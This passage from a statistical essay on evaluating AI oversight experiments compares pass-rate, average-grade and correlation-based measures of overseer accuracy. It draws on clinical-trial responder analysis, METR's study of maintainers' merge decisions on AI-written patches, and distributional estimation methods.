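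The same applies to an overseer's mistakes. Verdict accuracy and the cost rule for setting the overseer's pass mark both treat passing an output graded 5.9 as just as bad as passing one graded 1. In the running example, with a cutoff of 6, the assistant reduces false passes among 200 outputs from about 30 to about 25, or 14%. The remaining false passes are also closer to the cutoff, at 0.9 points below it on average instead of 1.1. The false passes' total shortfall drops from about 32 points to 24, or 25%. If the harm from a bad output grows with how bad it is, accuracy understates the assistant's value.

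### Responders in clinical trials

Medical researchers face this choice when they divide patients into "responders" and "non-responders". *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), the US Food and Drug Administration's edition of a guideline for trials in Europe, Japan and the United States, allows researchers to turn a measurement into categories, such as a diastolic blood pressure below 90 mmHg. According to the guideline, categories are most useful when they have "clear clinical relevance". Researchers should define them in the trial's protocol, because knowing the results could easily bias the choice, and should enlarge the sample to make up for the lost statistical power.

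An oversight experimenter could adopt all of this almost unchanged. The FDA also recommends that a trial generally have only one primary outcome. That would stop an experimenter from measuring both the average grade and the pass rate and then promoting whichever improved more.

The guideline doesn't specify what makes a category relevant. Snapinn and Jiang (2007), in *Responder analyses and the assessment of a clinically relevant treatment effect*, suggest that when doctors use a test value to decide whether to admit a patient to hospital or to operate, the share of patients who reach that value is highly relevant, regardless of the loss of statistical power. Most cutoffs aren't used for such decisions. When one is, researchers can also count the admissions or operations themselves.

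Snapinn and Jiang, statisticians at the drug company Amgen, were responding to a common argument for responder analysis. A large trial can detect an average improvement too small for any patient to notice. According to the argument, if researchers count only patients who improved a lot, a statistically significant result must mean that the drug makes a worthwhile difference.

A statistically significant difference in pass rates can be too small to matter, because the test rules out only that the two rates are equal. Suppose two models' grades have a standard deviation of 2 and averages of 6 and 6.04. With a cutoff of 8, the pass rates are 15.9% and 16.4%. An experimenter with 100,000 outputs per model would find this difference highly significant, although it is hardly worth having.

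Snapinn and Jiang recommend that researchers first test whether there is any effect, then judge whether it is large enough to matter. The test should usually use the original scale, since they calculate that using a cutoff would require between 1.6 and nearly 10 times as many patients. To judge whether the effect is large enough, they recommend looking at the difference in averages and at response rates for several cutoffs.

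They also object to the word "responder". If 30% of patients improve on a drug and 30% improve on a placebo, probably none of them improved because of the drug. Likewise, an assisted overseer who gets 75% of verdicts right may owe little of that to the assistant, since the unaided overseer in the running example gets 70% right.

Using the average still needs its own justification. The FDA's *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2023), a draft guidance, includes an example of a scale that measures symptom intensity well. If patients care most about their worst day, researchers would have little reason to average the scores over a week. Similarly, if an AI system's worst outputs do most of the damage, the share of outputs below a low cutoff could matter more than the average grade or the share that is good enough.

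### Would a maintainer merge it?

Software maintainers, who are responsible for a project's code, make a real pass–fail decision about every proposed change, or patch. They either merge it or ask for changes. In March 2026, METR published a study of how often maintainers would merge patches written by AI agents. The maintainers also rated each patch on a scale, so the study shows what difference the criterion makes.

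The patches came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects that scores patches automatically by running tests. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, to review 296 AI patches for 95 issues. Five models wrote the patches, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

For each patch, the maintainers chose between accepting it and requesting changes. They also rated how close it was to being mergeable, from 0% to 100%, and gave a reason for any rejection. They knew that the patches had passed an automated grader but not who or what had written them. METR counted AI patches as rejected if they failed the tests. To check this assumption, maintainers looked at 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, and only one issue had a valid patch that the tests had rejected. METR hadn't picked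 those patches at random, so the true rate could be higher.

To check how consistent the maintainers' standard was, METR also mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these patches, but they rated about 85% of the 47 at 80% progress or more, and the average rating was about 90%. Most of the rejected human patches must therefore have been fairly close to acceptable. METR takes this as a sign that the last step before merging is partly subjective.

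To allow for this, METR divided the AI merge rates by 68%. A model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%. The test pass rate was on average 24.2 percentage points higher than the adjusted merge rate, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

METR then repeated the analysis, this time counting a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it at 80% progress or more. METR reported the 85% for human patches. The other figures marked "about" follow from its published gaps, which imply that about 58% of the AI patches passed the tests.

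| | Would merge | At least 80% progress |
|---|---|---|
| Human patches | 68% | about 85% |
| AI patches | about 23% | about 34% |
| Gap below the test pass rate | 34.9 points | 23.8 points |
| AI patches, adjusted | about 33% | about 40% |
| Gap below the test pass rate, adjusted | 24.2 points | about 18 points |

The easier criterion reduced the unadjusted gap by about a third. More human patches also passed under it, so dividing by the human rate cancels part of the change. METR describes the adjusted results as very similar under the two criteria, with scores at roughly half the test pass rate. The table suggests a somewhat larger difference, but either way the tests overstate how many patches are usable.

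The size of the adjusted gap is less certain than its standard error suggests, because METR did not include the uncertainty in the human baseline. That baseline, 68%, is based on 47 patches and has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55% to 81%. That uncertainty alone would allow an adjusted gap of about 16 to 30 points.

Dividing by 68% also assumes that the maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. On that assumption, about 58% of the AI patches that passed the tests were as good as the human ones. If the maintainers accepted 10% of the bad patches, the figure would be about 50%.

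### What each criterion answers

People may want to know whether a project would merge a patch as it stands. Maintainers make this decision in practice, and they don't need to know about scales or cutoffs to do so.

But a request for changes usually leads to a revised patch. As METR points out, human developers revise their work in response to feedback, whereas these agents had a single attempt. If someone is going to repair a rejected patch, it matters a great deal whether it needs a new variable name or a new approach. A merge rate is the right measure on its own only when nobody will repair the rejected patches, for example if an agent works through a backlog and the project discards whatever the maintainers don't accept.

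The merge rate can miss improvements in the patches that fail. In one of METR's comparisons, Claude Opus 4's merge rate was barely higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. However, many of its failures had changed from patches that failed the tests to working patches with poor code quality. A project with someone to tidy up the code would have found the newer model much more useful.

The 80% criterion measures whether a patch is nearly ready. It depends less on the maintainers' disagreements about the last few details, which makes it useful as a robustness check. But no real decision depends on a patch reaching 80%, so the criterion would be hard to defend as the main outcome. METR also describes it both as more than 80% progress and as 80% or more. The difference could matter because people tend to give round numbers, so many patches may have scored exactly 80%.

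The merge decision is also a flawed measure because each maintainer applies a personal standard. The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so it's unclear from the study whether the project or that maintainer is unusually strict.

The choice of criterion has an even larger effect on METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests but about 8 minutes when judged by the merge decisions. The maintainers' strictness with all patches probably explains part of this drop, because METR fitted the curve to individual merge decisions. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because most tasks in the benchmark are similar in length. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most recent model in the study, and newer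 models might produce different results.

A developer who expects to repair the AI's work needs to know how long the repairs will take. METR's *Research Update*, a smaller study from August 2025, estimated that time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed tests written by the people who had originally solved the issues. METR staff then reviewed 15 of the patches and found that all of them needed further work before merging. Every patch had at least three kinds of fault, such as missing tests, poor documentation and formatting errors.

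A merge rate of zero out of 15 is weak evidence, since the true rate could be as high as 18%. The repair times are more informative. METR estimated that the patches would take an average of 42 minutes to fix, or 26 minutes for those that had passed the tests, while the original maintainers had needed an average of 1.3 hours to do each task from scratch. An AI with a merge rate of zero might therefore still have saved time. The repair times are rough estimates by people who had not written the original solutions, and they don't include the time needed to find out what is wrong.

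### Estimating a pass rate from the average

Even when a pass rate is the right target, the experimenter doesn't have to reduce the data to passes and fails to estimate it. If grades follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the share at or above a cutoff of *c* is

pass rate = Φ((*μ* − *c*)/*σ*)

The experimenter can estimate *μ* and *σ* from all the grades and put them into this formula. Statisticians call this the distributional approach. Sauzet (2025), in *Estimation of survival functions for events based on a continuous outcome*, credits the idea to Suissa, who proposed it in 1991. In 2012, Peacock and colleagues developed a version for comparing two groups.

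The estimate is more precise than counting because every grade contributes, including those far from the cutoff. Let *z* = (*μ* − *c*)/*σ*. With *n* grades, error in the estimated mean adds 1/*n* to the variance of the estimated *z*, and error in the estimated standard deviation adds *z*²/(2*n*). A small change in *z* changes the pass rate by φ(*z*) times as much, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve, so

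variance of the estimated pass rate ≈ φ(*z*)²(1 + *z*²/2)/*n*

The variance of a counted pass rate is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the true rate. The table compares the two methods for the 200 outputs in the running example, with standard errors in percentage points.

| Cutoff | Pass rate | Standard error, counting | Standard error, from the mean and standard deviation | Outputs needed for counting to be as precise |
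|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 3.5 | 2.8 | about 315 |
| 8 | 16% | 2.6 | 2.1 | about 305 |
| 9 | 7% | 1.8 | 1.3 | about 350 |
| 10 | 2% | 1.1 | 0.7 | about 510 |

The method helps more when the experimenter compares two models whose grades are equally spread out. An error in the estimated standard deviation then moves both pass rates in the same direction by nearly the same amount, so it almost cancels out of the difference. Suppose the second model's average is 6.5 instead of 6, and experts grade 200 outputs from each. With a cutoff of 8, the pass rates are 15.9% and 22.7%, a difference of 6.8 percentage points. Counting passes gives a standard error of 3.9 percentage points, so the difference would typically not be significant. The distributional estimate has a standard error of 2.7 percentage points, which makes the difference 2.5 standard errors, the same as for the half-point gap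 between the average grades.

Sauzet, Rehse and Breiding (2018) present software for these calculations in *distdichoR* and demonstrate it on birthweights. The babies of 483 mothers who smoked weighed 3,267 g on average, and those of 975 mothers who didn't weighed 3,453 g. Sauzet and colleagues estimate from the averages and standard deviations that 4.0% of the smokers' babies and 1.5% of the non-smokers' babies had a low birthweight (below 2,500 g). The difference is 2.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.4. Counting the babies below the cutoff would have given a standard error of nearly 1 point at those rates, because there would have been only about 33 of them in the whole sample.

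Their basic formula treats the standard deviation as known, so it leaves out the *z*²/2 term. This makes little difference when two groups have the same spread and similar averages, and the software can add a correction otherwise. The omission matters more for a single pass rate. With a cutoff of 10 in the running example, the basic formula would give a standard error of 0.4 points instead of 0.7.

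The software can also work from published averages, standard deviations and sample sizes. A reader of an oversight study that reports only these numbers could estimate the pass rate at any cutoff and run a rough cutoff sweep without the original grades. The method also works after a regression. An experimenter can adjust the average grades for task difficulty, then convert the adjusted averages to pass rates using the remaining spread. If several outputs respond to the same task, a multilevel model can allow for their similarity, as Sauzet and colleagues do for twins.

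The formula can also correct the pass rate for grading error, which counting can't do. Errors spread the grades out, so too many of them pass a high cutoff. If the grades in the running example have a reliability of 0.8, the standard deviation of true quality is 2 × √0.8, or about 1.8. With this figure, the formula gives a true quality of at least 8 for 13% of outputs, although 16% get a grade that high.

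### Estimating accuracy from the correlation

An experimenter can estimate verdict accuracy in a similar way. With both cutoffs at the median, accuracy is 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π, so an estimate of the correlation between the overseer's scores and the reference grades is also an estimate of accuracy. For *n* outputs, its standard error is approximately

√(1 − *r*²)/(π√*n*)

For the unaided overseer, with a correlation of 0.6 and 200 outputs, this standard error is 0.8/(π × 14.1), or 1.8 percentage points. Counting correct verdicts on the same outputs gives 3.2 points. An experimenter would have to count about 640 verdicts to estimate the overseer's accuracy as precisely as the correlation does from 200 outputs.

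Most debate experiments ask the overseer for a verdict and never collect a score. If the reference grades are full scores, the experimenter can still estimate how strongly the overseer's scores would have correlated with them. This estimate is called the biserial correlation. When half the outputs pass, it is the difference between the average grades of passed and failed outputs, divided by the standard deviation of the grades and multiplied by 0.627. For the unaided overseer, the averages are 6.96 and 5.04 and the standard deviation is 2, so the estimate is (1.92/2) × 0.627 = 0.60.

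| Overseer's data | Experts' data | Standard error of accuracy, 200 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | Pass–fail labels | 3.2 points |
| Verdicts | Full grades | 2.5 points |
| Scores | Full grades | 1.8 points |

The added precision helps with the comparison the experiment is meant to make. With 200 separate outputs per protocol, the assistant's gain of 4.2 percentage points has a standard error of 4.5 points if the experimenter counts verdicts, but 2.4 points if they use correlations. The chance of detecting the gain rises from 16% to 41%, the same as when testing the correlations themselves. The experimenter can therefore report the result as a familiar accuracy figure without losing power.

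However, the arcsine formula does not account for leniency. An overseer who adds a point to every score has an accuracy of 67.7%, but the formula still gives 70.5%. If the overseer's actual pass mark matters, the experimenter needs both averages and both standard deviations as well as the correlation. Statistical software can then calculate the probability that a score and a grade fall on the same side of their cutoffs. There is no short formula for the standard error, but the experimenter can estimate it by bootstrapping, which means drawing 200 outputs at random from the original 200, with repeats allowed, recalculating the accuracy, and repeating both steps several thousand times.

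### When the grades don't fit the curve

Estimating the pass rate from an assumed distribution of grades is more precise than counting passes. But if the grades don't follow that distribution, the estimate can be biased, and more data won't fix it. A counted pass rate is right on average however the grades are distributed.

Sauzet, Ofuya and Peacock (2015), in *Dichotomisation using a distributional approach when the outcome is skewed*, tested this with simulated data. They estimated the difference between two groups' pass rates by assuming a bell curve, then checked how often the 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference. The intervals worked well when the data were slightly skewed. When the data were strongly skewed and each group had 20 cases, the intervals contained the true difference 92% to 95% of the time in the middle half of the settings. With 500 cases per group, this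 fell to between 62% and 93%. The larger samples narrowed the intervals but did not remove the bias, so the intervals missed the true difference more often.

One way to deal with skew is to take the logarithm or the inverse of every grade, which may produce a bell curve. The pass rate stays the same as long as the experimenter transforms the cutoff too. Another option is to use the skew-normal distribution, a lopsided version of the bell curve. In the simulations with strong skew and 500 cases per group, it brought the intervals' coverage back to 95%, but it was less reliable than the ordinary bell curve when there was hardly any skew.

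These remedies can disagree. Sauzet and colleagues estimated how much the rate of premature birth differed between first-time mothers and others. After a transformation that didn't fit perfectly, the estimate was 1.9 percentage points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. With the skew-normal distribution, it was 1.0 points, and the interval included zero. Researchers who tried only one method would not have known that the conclusion depended on which method they used.

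The estimates are least reliable when the cutoff is far from the average, where few grades are available to show whether the curve fits. Such cutoffs are also where the method most reduces the number of outputs needed. Sauzet found this drop in reliability in simulations of a related method for measurements repeated over time. Confidence intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 93% of the time with a cutoff at 0, the starting average, and 85% with a cutoff 1.5 standard deviations higher.

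AI graders often use whole points, so a cutoff of 8 includes everything that rounds up to 8, and the experimenter should put 7.5 into the formula. Grades also pile up at the ends of short scales. The two sets of answers from *FactoryBench*, graded 0, 0.5 or 1, show how much this matters. Their estimates in the table use cutoffs of 0.25 and 0.75 to allow for rounding.

| Questions | Cutoff | Counted pass rate | Estimate from a bell curve |
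|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong setting | 0.5 | 48% | 49% |
| Wrong setting | 1 | 1% | 2% |
| Diagnosing faults | 0.5 | 24% | 43% |
| Diagnosing faults | 1 | 14% | 6% |

The estimates are close to the counts for the wrong-setting questions. They are badly wrong at both cutoffs for the fault questions, where most answers got zero and many of the rest got full marks. Using 0.5 instead of 0.25 would also have made the estimate in the top row far off, at 16%.

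The comparison in this table is a good check for any experiment, because anyone who has the grades can also count the passes. If the bell curve fits the running example's 200 grades, the counted and estimated pass rates should, in 95% of samples, differ by less than about 4 percentage points at a cutoff of 6 and about 3 points at a cutoff of 8. The experimenter should compare the two rates at several cutoffs and look at a histogram of the grades, since a curve can fit well in the middle but poorly at the ends.

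Estimates of accuracy also assume that the overseer's scores relate to the experts' grades in the same way across the whole scale, so this needs checking. The flaw-spotter and the connoisseur described earlier both have a correlation of 0.89 with the experts, so the arcsine formula gives both an accuracy of about 85%. But with a cutoff of 3, the flaw-spotter is actually 100% accurate and the connoisseur 80%. A plot of scores against grades would reveal the problem. For the unaided overseer in the running example, the counted and estimated accuracy should differ by no more than about 5 percentage points in 95% of samples.

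If the estimates fail these checks and no other curve fits, the experimenter should count passes and failures directly. The experiment plan should specify in advance which estimate is the main one and how large a discrepancy would rule it out.
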